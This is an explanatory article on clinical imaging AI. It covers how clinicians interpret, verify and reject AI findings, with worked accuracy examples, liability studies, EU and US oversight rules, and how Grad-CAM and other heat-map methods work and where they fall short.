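# Explainable and verifiable outputs in clinical imaging AI, and the clinician's ability to reject them

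## What imaging AI shows a clinician and what it means to reject it

Clinical imaging AI is software that analyses a medical image, such as an X-ray, a computed tomography (CT) scan or a microscope slide, and reports a finding, for example that a blood clot is present or that a lung nodule measures 8 mm. In almost every authorised use, a clinician sees the result and decides what to do with it. Radiologists, the doctors who interpret scans, are the main users.

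Radiology has had computer-aided detection for about 30 years, but the older programs searched for features that engineers had defined by hand, such as the shape, size or texture of a lesion. Most current tools use deep learning, in which a neural network (a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters) learns from labelled examples which patterns go with a disease. Brady, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement of five radiology societies, note that users may have little or no insight into how such a system reached its conclusion. Radiologists can ask a colleague to explain a finding they doubt, but when they doubt the software's finding they have to rely on the image, whatever the software displays, and their own judgment.

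The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices for sale, keeps a public list of those that contain AI. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 authorisations on it up to June 2026. Radiology accounted for 1,230 of them, or 76%. Many are successive versions of the same product, and merging these left 878 distinct radiology devices. Both radiology figures include more than tools that flag disease, because about a quarter of all entries on the list are scanners and other imaging systems, in which AI typically reconstructs or cleans up the picture. The list is incomplete, and it records permission to sell a device, not how many hospitals use it.

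### One scan, from scanner to signed report

Suppose a patient arrives at an emergency department short of breath. The doctor suspects a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs, and orders a CT scan of the lung arteries. Staff inject a contrast dye that makes blood vessels appear bright white, and the scanner produces hundreds of cross-sectional images. A clot shows up as a dark patch inside a bright vessel. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) examines 117,063 such scans from a large academic health system that introduced an AI tool for finding clots between 2019 and 2022, and describes what happens to a scan there.

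*Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, explains that software usually standardises an image's pixel values and resizes it before it enters a network. The network then passes those numbers through many layers of arithmetic and produces a score, such as 0.82 for a clot. A high score roughly means that the image resembles the training images with a clot more than those without one, but a score of 0.82 does not necessarily mean that the patient has an 82% chance of a clot.

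A threshold turns the score into a flag. If the developer sets the threshold at 0.5, a score of 0.82 becomes "clot detected" and a score of 0.41 becomes "no clot detected". With a lower threshold, the tool catches more clots but also raises more false alarms. The radiologist often can't choose the threshold and may never see the score. The tool that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied, for example, gives only a yes or no.

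If the output is yes, the scan moves to the top of the radiologist's queue with a bright orange alert. The alert shows a preview of the key slice with a heat map over the suspicious region, and the radiologist can open the whole scan from it. If the output is no, the scan keeps its place in the queue and gets a grey indicator. Either way, a radiologist reads the images, sometimes after a trainee's preliminary reading, and signs a report that the treating doctor acts on.

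Rejection can be hard to detect in this process. A radiologist who signs "no embolism" on a flagged scan has rejected the flag, even if they clicked nothing and gave no reason. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues had to find the disagreements by extracting the diagnosis from each written report and comparing it with the tool's result.

### The forms an output takes

An output is whatever the tool reports about the image, and the lung-clot flag is the simplest kind. *The clinician-AI interface* (McNamara, Yi and Lotter, 2024) reviewed 104 AI products for image interpretation that the FDA cleared between January 2016 and October 2023. Triage tools, which flag a whole scan for earlier review, made up 59%. Another 19% were detection tools, which place marks on the image while the clinician reads it. Diagnosis tools give a score or category, such as a suspicion level from 1 to 10, and some products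 both mark and score. Tools meant to interpret an image without a clinician existed for only one application.

McNamara and colleagues write that triage tools do not mark the location of a finding, but the lung-clot tool shows a heat map on a preview slice. The regulatory category is therefore an imperfect guide to what appears on the screen. It is a better guide to what the clinician may do with the alert. *AI in imaging*, a review of the regulations, quotes the conditions of use for triage devices, which state that clinicians who receive an alert remain "ultimately responsible for reviewing full images". Under these conditions, nobody should accept a triage flag as a diagnosis.

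Other outputs are measurements. According to *Qure.ai Adds Two FDA Clearances* (2026), a company press release, one newly cleared product detects lung nodules between 4 and 30 mm across and reports their volume and diameter. A radiologist can agree that a nodule exists but reject the reported diameter.

The newest form of output is a draft sentence or whole report, which generative AI writes for the radiologist to edit and sign. *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) states that no device on the FDA list used generative AI as of September 2026, though this is Mesko's reading of the list, not an FDA statement. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, reported in June 2026 that an Aidoc tool that generates chest X-ray reports had received the FDA's "breakthrough" designation, which gives it priority treatment but is not a clearance. In August, the FDA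 (2026) asked for comments on how it should regulate generative devices. One risk in its discussion paper, as summarised in the law firm Mintz's newsletter *FDA In Flux* (2026), is that invented content "may appear authentic to users", and a false sentence in fluent radiological prose does look like any other sentence in the report.

### How often a flag is right

Three standard measures describe how well a tool separates patients with a disease from patients without it.

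- Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the tool flags.
- Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom the tool leaves unflagged.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who do have the disease.

Developers usually advertise sensitivity and specificity. Positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the disease, matters most to a clinician looking at a flag, and it depends on how common the disease is among the patients scanned.

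Suppose 100 of 1,000 scans show a lung clot, and the tool has a sensitivity of 0.88 and a specificity of 0.86. Both values are pooled results from a meta-analysis by Soffer and colleagues (2021) that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite.

| | Clot present | No clot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags the scan | 88 | 126 | 214 |
| Tool does not flag the scan | 12 | 774 | 786 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

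The tool flags 88 of the 100 patients with a clot. It also wrongly flags 126 (14%) of the 900 patients without one. The positive predictive value is 88/214, or 41%, so a radiologist should reject 59% of the flags. Of the 786 patients the tool doesn't flag, 774 (about 98.5%) have no clot.

The figures are illustrative. The sensitivity and specificity average over several networks and describe no particular product, and the 100 clots per 1,000 scans is a round number. With *p* for the proportion of patients who have the disease, the general formula is:

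positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

If 200 of the 1,000 patients had a clot, 61% of the flags would be right, but if only 50 had one, just 25% of the flags would be. The same software will therefore produce more false flags at a hospital that scans more low-risk patients. Radiologists at the health system described above agreed with 84% of positive flags, which could mean that the tool was more accurate or clots were more common there than in this example, or that the radiologists agreed with some false flags.

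Radiologists also have to check flags and negatives differently. For a flag, the radiologist looks at the marked slice and rejects the flag if it is false, as most are in this example. A negative has no marked slice, so finding the 12 missed clots, roughly one in every 65 unflagged scans, requires reading all 786 in full.

### Outputs, explanations and what a clinician can check

An explanation is material that accompanies an output and is meant to show the user why the model produced it. For example, "Clot in the right lower lung" is an output, and a coloured heat map of the regions that raised the score is an explanation. McNamara and colleagues class both boxes and heat maps as location-based explanations. However, a box around a suspected haemorrhage describes the patient and is wrong if there is no blood there, whereas a heat map describes what influenced the model and can be accurate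 even when the diagnosis is wrong.

Even on that generous definition, giving no explanation was more common among the 104 products than giving any one kind, largely because triage tools dominate the market. The products that did offer an explanation usually gave a location. Five products described a finding in words such as "round", five gave quantities such as size, and one retrieved similar cases from its training data.

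An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model actually used, and plausible if it looks convincing to a clinician. It can be one without the other. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* gives the example of models for detecting a collapsed lung on chest X-rays, some of which rely on the chest drain that doctors insert to treat the condition. An overlay that highlights the drain is faithful but implausible, and a radiologist would rightly become suspicious of the model. If the overlay instead highlights the collapsed lung while the model relies on the drain, the explanation is plausible but unfaithful. The review treats this second case as more worrying because the overlay looks the same as a good explanation. The way software computes these overlays also affects how faithful they are.

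An output is verifiable if the clinician can establish, from available evidence and with reasonable effort, whether it is right about the patient. A marked clot on a CT slice is usually verifiable, because the radiologist can open the slice and look for the dark patch in the bright vessel without needing an explanation of the network. By contrast, RTTNews' *FDA Clears AI Tool That Predicts Breast Cancer Risk Years Before Diagnosis* (2026) describes mammogram software that estimates a woman's risk of developing breast cancer within three, four or five years. The radiologist cannot tell from today's image whether that estimate is right, and a faithful account of how the model reached it would not settle the question either.

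The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* describes a related test in US law. Whether some software that supports clinical decisions is regulated as a device depends partly on whether a professional can "independently review the basis for the recommendations". The test has little effect in radiology because software that analyses medical images is a regulated device in any case. It also differs slightly from verifiability, since a clinician may be able to review the basis for a recommendation and still be unable to tell whether the recommendation is correct.

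### Rejection and the two ways to get it wrong

A clinician rejects an output when they discard it and rely instead on their own reading, a colleague's reading or a further test. Since the clinician may accept or reject the output, and the output may be right or wrong, there are four possible results.

| | Clinician accepts the output | Clinician rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| Output is right | Correct acceptance | Underreliance: the clinician discards a right output |
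| Output is wrong | Overreliance: the clinician follows a wrong output. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice in place of one's own examination of the evidence, pushes cases into this cell | Correct rejection |

The table covers negatives as well as flags. A radiologist who trusts "no clot detected" on one of the 12 missed scans is overrelying on the AI just as much as one who confirms a false alarm, and the consequences are probably worse. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite figures showing that pulmonary embolism kills more than 30% of untreated patients and under 10% of those treated appropriately. A confirmed false alarm exposes a patient without a clot to blood-thinning drugs and their risk of bleeding.

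A single accuracy figure can't adequately summarize all this, as the 1,000 scans show. A radiologist who accepted every output would be correct for 862 patients, while one who rejected every flag and accepted every negative would be correct for 900 but miss every clot. For the same reason, a high rejection rate can't be judged good or bad until someone has established which rejected outputs were wrong.

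Automation bias, a habit of mind, is easily confused with overreliance, which is an outcome. A radiologist may study a difficult scan carefully and still agree with a wrong flag, which is overreliance without automation bias. Another may show automation bias by signing off a correct flag after barely looking, but no error results. Hospitals most want help from AI when staff are tired or too few, and Brady and colleagues warn that these conditions may strengthen automation bias.

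### What a reader study can measure

To fill in the four cells, researchers need to know the correct answer for each image, which hospitals often don't have. Most of the experimental evidence therefore comes from reader studies, in which clinicians interpret a fixed set of images with and without the AI output. Researchers first establish a reference answer for each case, for instance from a biopsy, later scans or an expert panel. Then either each reader interprets the cases both ways, often several weeks apart so that they forget the images, or researchers randomly assign each reader to one condition. Researchers compare the answers to see how the AI output changed them.

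When the reader sees the output also matters. They may see it from the start (concurrent reading) or only after recording their own opinion (second-reader use), or it may determine which images they look at first (triage). Brady and colleagues point out that these modes can affect how researchers analyse relative performance, so a result from one mode does not transfer directly to another.

Reader studies usually contain far more disease than a clinic does. Clinicians' time is expensive, and they would spend most of it on normal scans if only one in ten showed a clot, so researchers enrich the set, perhaps until half the cases are abnormal. With 500 clots in 1,000 scans, the same tool as before would produce 440 true flags and 70 false ones. A reader should then reject only 14% of its flags, compared with 59% when one scan in ten shows a clot. Readers who learn during such a study that flags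 are usually right would therefore trust them too much in the clinic.

A second departure from practice is that researchers plant errors, attaching wrong outputs to chosen cases, because a decent tool may make too few mistakes on a few dozen images to study how readers respond to them. This helps isolate cause and effect, since some readers can see a right output and others a wrong one on the same image. But the researchers decide how many errors there are and how obvious they look. A glaring error may put readers on guard for the rest of the session, while a subtle one may mislead them more often than a real tool's errors would. These studies therefore estimate how far a wrong output sways a clinician once it appears, but how many patients it would affect depends on how often the real tool errs, and in what way.

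Clinicians in reader studies also know that no patient is waiting for their answer, and they may lack the earlier scans and clinical notes they would normally consult. These differences alone may change how they behave. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues compare their hospital data with an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in which 227 radiologists examined chest X-rays and gave the AI's information too little weight, the opposite of automation bias. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a review of AI in cancer pathology, finds that most evidence for detection and triage tools in that field also comes from reader studies and tests on past cases, with fewer evaluations in live use. Hospital records cover real patients and real time pressure, but nobody goes back to establish the truth for every scan, so the records mostly show that clinician and software disagreed, without showing which was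 right.

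## Why clinicians want to be able to reject an AI finding

Clinicians have four main reasons for wanting to be able to reject an AI finding. They are responsible for the report, they know things about the patient that the software doesn't, many of the flags they see are false, and the software may work less well on their scanners and patients than it did in testing. Some of these reasons show only that somebody should check the output, while others suggest that the clinician is more likely than the software to be right.

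Kuang, Fong and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 doctors at a polyclinic, a public primary care centre, in Singapore for *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage*. The interviews were about Lunit INSIGHT CXR, a commercial tool that sorts chest X-rays into normal or abnormal and displays a heat map beside a table of suspected abnormalities. If the result is normal, the doctor can act on the X-ray at once, and a radiologist reports it by the next day. If the result is abnormal, a radiologist reports it the same day. Doctors can depart from either route by asking for an early report on a "normal" X-ray or by acting on an "abnormal" one without waiting for the report.

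The interviewees were family doctors, not radiologists. One of the researchers had overseen the tool's introduction, and he stopped attending the interviews after two sessions so that people would feel free to criticise the tool, though some may still have held back.

### The clinician answers for the report

Whoever signs a report or treats the patient usually takes the blame for a mistake. One Singapore doctor objected to a future without radiologists' reports because "100 percent of the responsibility will then fall upon the family doctor". Radiologists disagree about how much of the blame they should bear. *Radiologist burnout*, a review of how AI affects radiologists' working lives, cites a European Society of Radiology survey in which 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to bear legal responsibility for harm involving AI. Another 41% wanted the radiologist and the manufacturer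 to share it. Courts had so far seemed reluctant to hold developers liable, according to *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2020 article on the UK and Ireland.

It seems unfair to hold someone responsible for a decision they can't change, which is a good reason to let clinicians reject AI findings. But it gives little reason to think they will reject the right ones. A radiologist is as responsible for wrongly dismissing a clot as for wrongly reporting one.

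Responsibility can also make doctors less willing to judge for themselves. The Singapore doctors who felt unsure of their X-ray reading preferred to wait for the radiologist, and one mentioned the legal consequences of being wrong. They wanted a second human opinion more than the power to overrule software.

### The clinician knows things the model never saw

The Singapore tool analyses one X-ray at a time, without the patient's history or earlier images. One doctor described following up a patient with consolidation, a patch of lung filled with fluid, usually because of pneumonia. She wanted to know whether the patch had shrunk since the last X-ray, but the tool could only highlight it as abnormal again.

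In this example, the tool is right that the image shows a patch. The doctor rejects the suggestion that the patient needs urgent attention, because she knows the patient is recovering. It would be wrong to count her decision as an AI error or as underreliance.

Other doctors wanted to be able to talk to the AI. They can phone a radiologist, explain what they suspect and ask for another look at a particular area. One doctor thought a similar exchange with the AI might give him more confidence in it.

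This reason is stronger than responsibility because it identifies cases in which the clinician has better information. Researchers call the hoped-for result diagnostic complementarity, which *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* defines as a radiologist and an AI system performing better together than either does alone. To achieve it, the clinician has to overrule the software when the extra information matters and accept its finding otherwise. Knowing that a patient has a fever may help a doctor interpret a hazy patch, but it doesn't help much to decide whether a nodule measures 7 mm or 9 mm. The clinician's advantage would shrink if developers gave their tools access to earlier scans and clinical notes.

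### Thresholds set for sensitivity produce many false flags

The Singapore clinic lowered the tool's threshold from the default of 0.15 to 0.10 so that fewer abnormal X-rays would pass as normal, accepting more false alarms in return. In a local test at the lower threshold, the tool had a sensitivity of 93.2% and a specificity of 71.7%. The doctors noticed the false alarms. One said the tool tended to "overcall certain things", so he preferred to wait for the radiologist when it reported an abnormality.

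Kuang and colleagues also report a positive predictive value of 76.7%, which would mean that about three in four flags were right. With that sensitivity and specificity, this figure is only possible if about half of the X-rays in the test were abnormal. If 200 of every 1,000 patients at a clinic had an abnormal X-ray, the tool would correctly flag 186 of them and wrongly flag 226 of the other 800, so 55% of its flags would be false. It would call the remaining 588 X-rays normal and be wrong about 14 of them, or 2.4%.

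This is probably the best reason for wanting to reject flags, because such a tool is meant to have some of its flags rejected. A low threshold makes sense only if someone removes the false flags afterwards. A clinician who accepted every flag would cause hundreds of unnecessary follow-up scans and referrals.

The same argument gives little support for rejecting negative results. In the example, a doctor who overruled the tool's "normal" results at random would almost always be wrong. To find the 14 patients the tool missed, the doctor would need a specific sign of trouble on the image or in the patient.

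### Models can fail on unfamiliar scanners and patients

A neural network learns from images from particular hospitals, machines and patients, and its accuracy may fall when any of these change. *Radiologist burnout* adds that current algorithms perform poorly on poor-quality images, atypical patterns and rare lesions, all of which may be underrepresented in a developer's test set.

It is hard to tell from the Singapore figures whether this has happened. Between 8 May and 18 July 2025, the tool classified 410 of 587 X-rays, or 70%, as abnormal. If it was performing as it had in the local test, about 64% of the patients must have had an abnormality. That seems high, given that Kuang and colleagues write that many X-rays in primary care show nothing clinically important. Perhaps these patients were unusually ill, or the radiologists who judged the test X-rays counted minor findings such as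 old scars as abnormal. Or perhaps the tool raised false flags more often in daily use than in the test. The interview study didn't measure how many flags the radiologists confirmed, so its figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

A doctor looking at a single X-ray can't tell from a score of 0.82 whether the model is reliable on images from that scanner. An unfamiliar scanner is therefore a reason to distrust a tool in general, but it rarely helps the doctor decide which outputs to reject. The hospital is better placed to catch this kind of failure because it can compare hundreds of outputs with the final reports, then change the threshold or stop using the tool.

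### What clinicians ask to see

In *What Clinicians Want* (2019), Tonekaboni and colleagues interviewed intensive care and emergency staff, who wanted to know which facts about a patient led to a prediction so they could compare them with their own judgment, especially when they disagreed with the model. The pathologists whom Cai and colleagues interviewed for *Hello AI* (2019) asked more about the tool as a whole, including its known weaknesses and whether it tended to overcall or undercall cancer. This matters for the threshold problem because a doctor who knows that a tool overcalls has a reason to doubt its flags more than its negatives.

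Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina observed radiologists using AI in three departments of a US hospital (*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, 2022). The AI results often differed from the radiologists' own judgments and came without an explanation, which left the radiologists less certain than before. Radiologists in only one department regularly investigated the AI results and worked them into their own diagnoses.

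In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) asked 33 participants to rate displays of chest X-rays with an AI diagnosis. The diagnosis appeared either alone or with a heat map, a bounding box, a written report, a chatbot conversation, or one of the four pairings of a visual option with a text option. Of the participants, 88% agreed that it is important for AI to explain its diagnosis, including 64% who agreed strongly.

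The table gives the average ratings, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), for no explanation and for four of the eight options.

| Shown with the diagnosis | Understandable | Complete | Speeds up diagnosis | Usable in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3.24 | 1.85 | 2.64 | 2.64 |
| Heat map | 2.73 | 2.03 | 2.06 | 2.42 |
| Bounding box | 3.67 | 2.91 | 3.36 | 3.55 |
| Written report | 3.70 | 3.24 | 3.06 | 3.36 |
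| Bounding box and report | 4.18 | 3.91 | 3.82 | 3.88 |

The box with a report scored highest on every measure. The heat map was the worst of the single options, and on three of the four measures it scored lower than giving no explanation. It still scored poorly with a chatbot added, and its score for usability in practice was slightly lower (2.39).

Unlike a heat map, a box or a report is mostly an output, containing claims about the patient that a doctor can compare with the X-ray, though Wagner and Schlippe call all three explanations. So although nearly all the participants said they wanted explanations from the AI, they most liked a fuller and more specific account of the patient.

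That interpretation goes a little beyond the data, and the survey was small. About 15% of the respondents counted as physicians were medical students, only 12% specialised in radiology, and most said they had no experience of AI-based diagnosis. They also rated just a few examples of each display, so one unusually poor heat map could have lowered the ratings for heat maps as a whole.

The Singapore doctors, who had used a heat map with real patients, were more positive about it. One said it was good at drawing his attention to a single abnormality. Another said that when a patient had many, "the whole heat map lights up" and he couldn't make a decision. Their heat map also came with a table naming the suspected findings, so they didn't have to guess what the colours meant. A heat map may well be more useful for showing doctors where to look than for explaining the AI's finding, which would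 account for both results.

### How liability can discourage rejection

A radiologist who overrules the software may later have to defend the decision in court. Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher at Brown University, and colleagues have tested how jurors might react. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes their first experiment, in which more than 1,300 members of the public read about two lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and in the other, a radiologist had missed an abnormality in a patient's chest. The researchers varied what they told participants about AI but kept the radiologist's mistake the same.

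In the case where the radiologist missed a brain bleed, about 56% of participants sided with the patient when the description didn't mention AI. Half did when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters did when the AI had found it. Bernstein suggests that people tend to think AI "gets everything perfect", which would make a radiologist who contradicts it look careless.

Telling participants how often the AI was wrong made them more lenient. Some of those who read that both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed were also told the AI's false omission rate, the share of its negative results that are wrong. This reduced support for the patient from a half to a third. For a radiologist who has overruled a flag, the share of flags that are false would be more relevant. It was 59% in the earlier example of 1,000 scans. A juror who knew that figure might more easily believe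 that a careful radiologist could wrongly dismiss a flag.

The group's second experiment looked at how the radiologist had worked. *Nature Health* published it on 10 March 2026, according to Penn State, where one of the researchers is a professor. The preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, describes a 50-year-old who arrives at an emergency department with neurological symptoms and has a brain CT scan. The AI correctly flags a bleed, but the radiologist reports none. Doctors then give t-PA, a drug that breaks down clots and can make bleeding worse, to the patient, who suffers permanent brain damage.

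The researchers randomly assigned 282 participants to one of two versions. In the first, the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI's result visible. In the second, the radiologist read the scan first without the AI's result and then again with it. Participants then decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care.

| | Participants | Found that the radiologist had breached the duty |
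|---|---|---|
| One reading, with the AI's result | 142 | 106 (nearly 75%) |
| Two readings, first without the AI | 140 | 74 (53%) |

The difference of 22 percentage points is large and unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0002). The radiologist made the same mistake and overruled the same correct flag in both versions. According to AuntMinnie, Bernstein and colleagues suggest that jurors may see the two readings as a sign of deliberate professional judgment. The extra reading may take more of the radiologist's time, which a hospital would have to weigh against the legal protection.

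In both experiments, people read a short written summary and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with one another. AJMC (2026), a health policy news site, also notes that it is unknown whether a second reading would help a radiologist if the AI also missed the abnormality. The direction of the effect fits earlier work by another group, Tobia and colleagues, who found potential jurors surprisingly favourable to doctors' use of AI advice, according to Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability*.

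If radiologists expect juries to behave like this, they have a reason to accept flags they believe are false. In the 1,000-scan example, correctly dismissing the 126 false flags brings a radiologist no legal benefit, because there was no clot to miss, but wrongly dismissing one of the 88 true flags could lead to a case like the ones above. The cautious course is to order another test or mention the possible finding in the report, even when the image looks normal. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some hospitals also store the AI's marks permanently with the images, and a patient's lawyer could presumably use them as evidence.

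Acting on a false AI finding can also harm patients, for example through unnecessary blood thinners, and a patient could sue over that. Neither of Bernstein's experiments included such a case. They also measured jurors' opinions, so they show that the incentive probably exists but not how many radiologists act on it.

### What EU and US law require

The European Union's AI Act sets extra duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk, including most imaging AI. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, a medical device containing AI is high-risk if an outside body has to assess it before it goes on sale. EU device law requires this assessment for the vast majority of such products, including diagnostic imaging software.

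Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight, requires the provider of a high-risk system to supply it in a form that lets the people overseeing it "disregard, override or reverse" its output, according to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The system must also enable them to understand its limitations, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. These requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves providers some room to decide what a particular tool needs.

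Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't yet apply to medical devices. It was due to apply from 2 August 2027, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, moved the date to 2 August 2028. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*).

Even then, many tools may be exempt, because the Act will cover a system already on the market before that date only if its design later changes significantly. A private hospital could therefore buy a tool in 2027 and use it for years without the tool ever having to satisfy Article 14. Providers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, and this deadline may apply to tools made for public hospitals.

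The rules could change again before 2028. The European Commission has proposed making device law the main framework for medical AI, with the AI Act applying only to a limited extent. The European Parliament's health committee has also backed removing requirements that appear in both laws, according to *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* on the Romanian news site Calea Europeană. The committee still wants medical institutions to have rules on human oversight of high-risk devices, so the substance of Article 14 might survive in another law.

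In US law, the "independently review the basis" test for decision-support software comes from the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The test doesn't exempt image analysis, so a lung-clot detector would still be a regulated device even if it came with a perfect explanation. Because the test only determines which products the FDA regulates as devices, it doesn't give radiologists any right to overrule software. For triage tools, the authority to do so comes more directly from the conditions of use.

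### Permission to reject and the ability to know when to

Participants in the Wagner and Schlippe survey were free to disagree with the AI, since no patient depended on their answers and no court would examine them. For each kind of explanation, they saw one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis. Across all kinds of explanation, 50% trusted the incorrect diagnoses.

The heat map led to the most false diagnoses, but even with the favourite display, a bounding box and a report, 32% of participants' diagnoses were false and another 20% were partly false. Each method had only one incorrect case, so an unusually difficult X-ray could explain why one method did worse than another. That is less likely to explain the overall result, which is that participants accepted wrong answers about half the time even though they were free to reject them.

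A law, a hospital or a software designer can give clinicians permission to reject an AI output. To know when to reject it, a clinician needs evidence that would look different if the output were wrong. With an override button, a radiologist could reject either a five-year breast cancer risk score or an AI flag for a blood clot in the lung, but could check only the flag against the scan.

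## Activation maps and what they reveal about a model

Many AI findings come with a heat map, also called an attribution map, which scores each region of an image by its influence on the model's output. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* describes these maps as the most widely used explanations in radiology. However, recent tests suggest that false positives often come with heat maps as convincing as those for true positives, and the way software computes the maps partly explains why.

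### How Grad-CAM builds a heat map

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced the best-known method, gradient-weighted class activation mapping (Grad-CAM). It was designed for convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image and record how strongly each filter responds at each position. Each filter's responses form a grid of numbers called a feature map. Filters in the last convolutional layer respond to complex patterns, such as parts of an object, and their feature maps still show roughly where each pattern lies. Grad-CAM turns these maps into a heat map in five steps.

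1. The software takes a finding, such as a collapsed lung, and calculates the gradient of its score for every cell of every feature map. The gradient is the rate at which the score would rise if the number in that cell rose slightly.
2. It averages the gradients over each feature map. This average is the map's weight, which is positive if the pattern raises the score and negative if the pattern lowers it.
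3. It multiplies each feature map by its weight and adds the results cell by cell.
4. It sets every negative total to zero.
5. It enlarges the grid to the size of the image and colours it.

With *A*ᵏ for feature map *k*, *y* for the score and *Z* for the number of cells in a map, the first four steps are:

*α*ₖ = (1/*Z*) × Σᵢⱼ ∂*y*/∂*A*ᵏᵢⱼ

heat map = max(0, Σₖ *α*ₖ*A*ᵏ)

Suppose a small network for detecting a collapsed lung has only two feature maps, each a 2×2 grid of cells. On an X-ray, a collapsed lung often shows a thin line at its edge, with no blood vessels between the line and the chest wall. The first map responds to this line, and the second responds to vessels that reach the chest wall, which are evidence against a collapse. Real feature maps rarely have such clear meanings. Raising any cell in the first map by 1 raises the network's score for a collapsed lung by 0.5, while raising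 any cell in the second by 1 lowers it by 0.5, so the maps' weights are 0.5 and −0.5.

| Cell | Edge line (*A*¹) | Vessels (*A*²) | Weighted sum | After zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Upper right | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Lower left | 0 | 4 | −2 | 0 |
| Lower right | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Total | 6 | 5 | 0.5 | 3 |

The heat map is bright in the upper half and empty in the lower half. If another patient has the same edge line but no vessels reaching the chest wall, the second feature map contains only zeros. This patient's heat map is identical to the first patient's, although the network has detected no evidence against a collapse.

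Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, explain that in one common type of network the score equals the total of the weighted sums plus a constant. If that constant is zero, the first patient scores 0.5 and the second scores 3. The usual conversion to a scale from 0 to 1 turns these into 0.62 and 0.95. At a threshold of 0.5, the tool would flag both patients and show the same heat map for each, even though their scores are very different.

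Selvaraju and colleagues zero the negative cells because these probably belong to other categories, and because the maps located objects less accurately without this step. That makes sense for finding a dog in a photograph, but a radiologist who doubts a flag would like to know what counted against it. Reversing the sign of the gradients produces a second map that shows this. In the example, it would highlight the lower half of the first patient's X-ray.

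Chapagai and colleagues describe the activation map as a spatial rearrangement of evidence that the score already summarises. A bright map beside a high score therefore gives a radiologist no independent confirmation of that score.

### Why a heat map can't single out a small nodule

Many networks end with feature maps of only 7 by 7 cells. On a chest image 350 mm wide, each cell is 50 mm wide, so a small lung nodule of 10 mm would fill about 3% of its cell. Enlarging the map blends neighbouring cells into smooth contours, which makes it look far more precise than its 49 values. A bright patch can suggest which part of the lung to inspect, but not which of several small shadows there raised the score.

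Finer grids help somewhat. The networks in the original Grad-CAM work had final maps of 14 by 14 cells, so each cell would be 25 mm wide on the same chest. Chapagai and colleagues used 10 by 10 cells, which would each be 35 mm wide. Newer designs don't necessarily solve the problem. In a nodule example in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026), every model's map covered a broad area of lung instead of the small lesion.

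CT and MRI scans are three-dimensional, so a useful activation map must also highlight the right slice. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist rated 150 Grad-CAM maps from a network that analyses whole scans, 50 from each of three datasets. Only 37 (25%) highlighted the slice containing the lesion, and none pointed accurately to the lesion's core. A radiologist who used such a map to choose which slice to open would usually open the wrong one.

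### Other ways to compute an attribution map

Some methods calculate gradients for the pixels themselves, which gives finer but often noisy maps. SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the image, computes a map for each and averages them. When a network's score is near its limit, small changes to the image barely move it, so the gradient can be close to zero even at important pixels. Integrated Gradients addresses this by starting from a baseline image, often completely black, brightening it step by step into the real image and adding up the gradients along the way. With *x* for the image, *b* for the baseline and *S* for the score, the attribution is (*x* − *b*) × ∫₀¹ ∂*S*(*b* + *t*(*x* − *b*))/∂*x* d*t*. The attributions of all the pixels add up to the difference in score between the real image and the baseline, but a pixel that is the same in both images always gets zero. With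 a black baseline, the dark air around a collapsed lung would receive almost no attribution, even if the network relied on it.

Perturbation methods change the image and measure how the model's score changes. The simplest, occlusion, hides one patch at a time, and a large fall in the score means the patch mattered. LIME divides the image into irregular regions, hides many different combinations of them and fits a simple model that estimates each region's effect. SHAP uses a rule from game theory to give each region its average contribution across combinations of other regions. These methods measure the network's behaviour more directly than Grad-CAM does, but they are slow. Chapagai and colleagues used 1,000 altered images for each LIME map and, because of the computation required, ran LIME and SHAP on no more than 500 X-rays per site. An X-ray with a grey square over the heart is also unlike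 anything in the training data, so the score may change because of the square itself.

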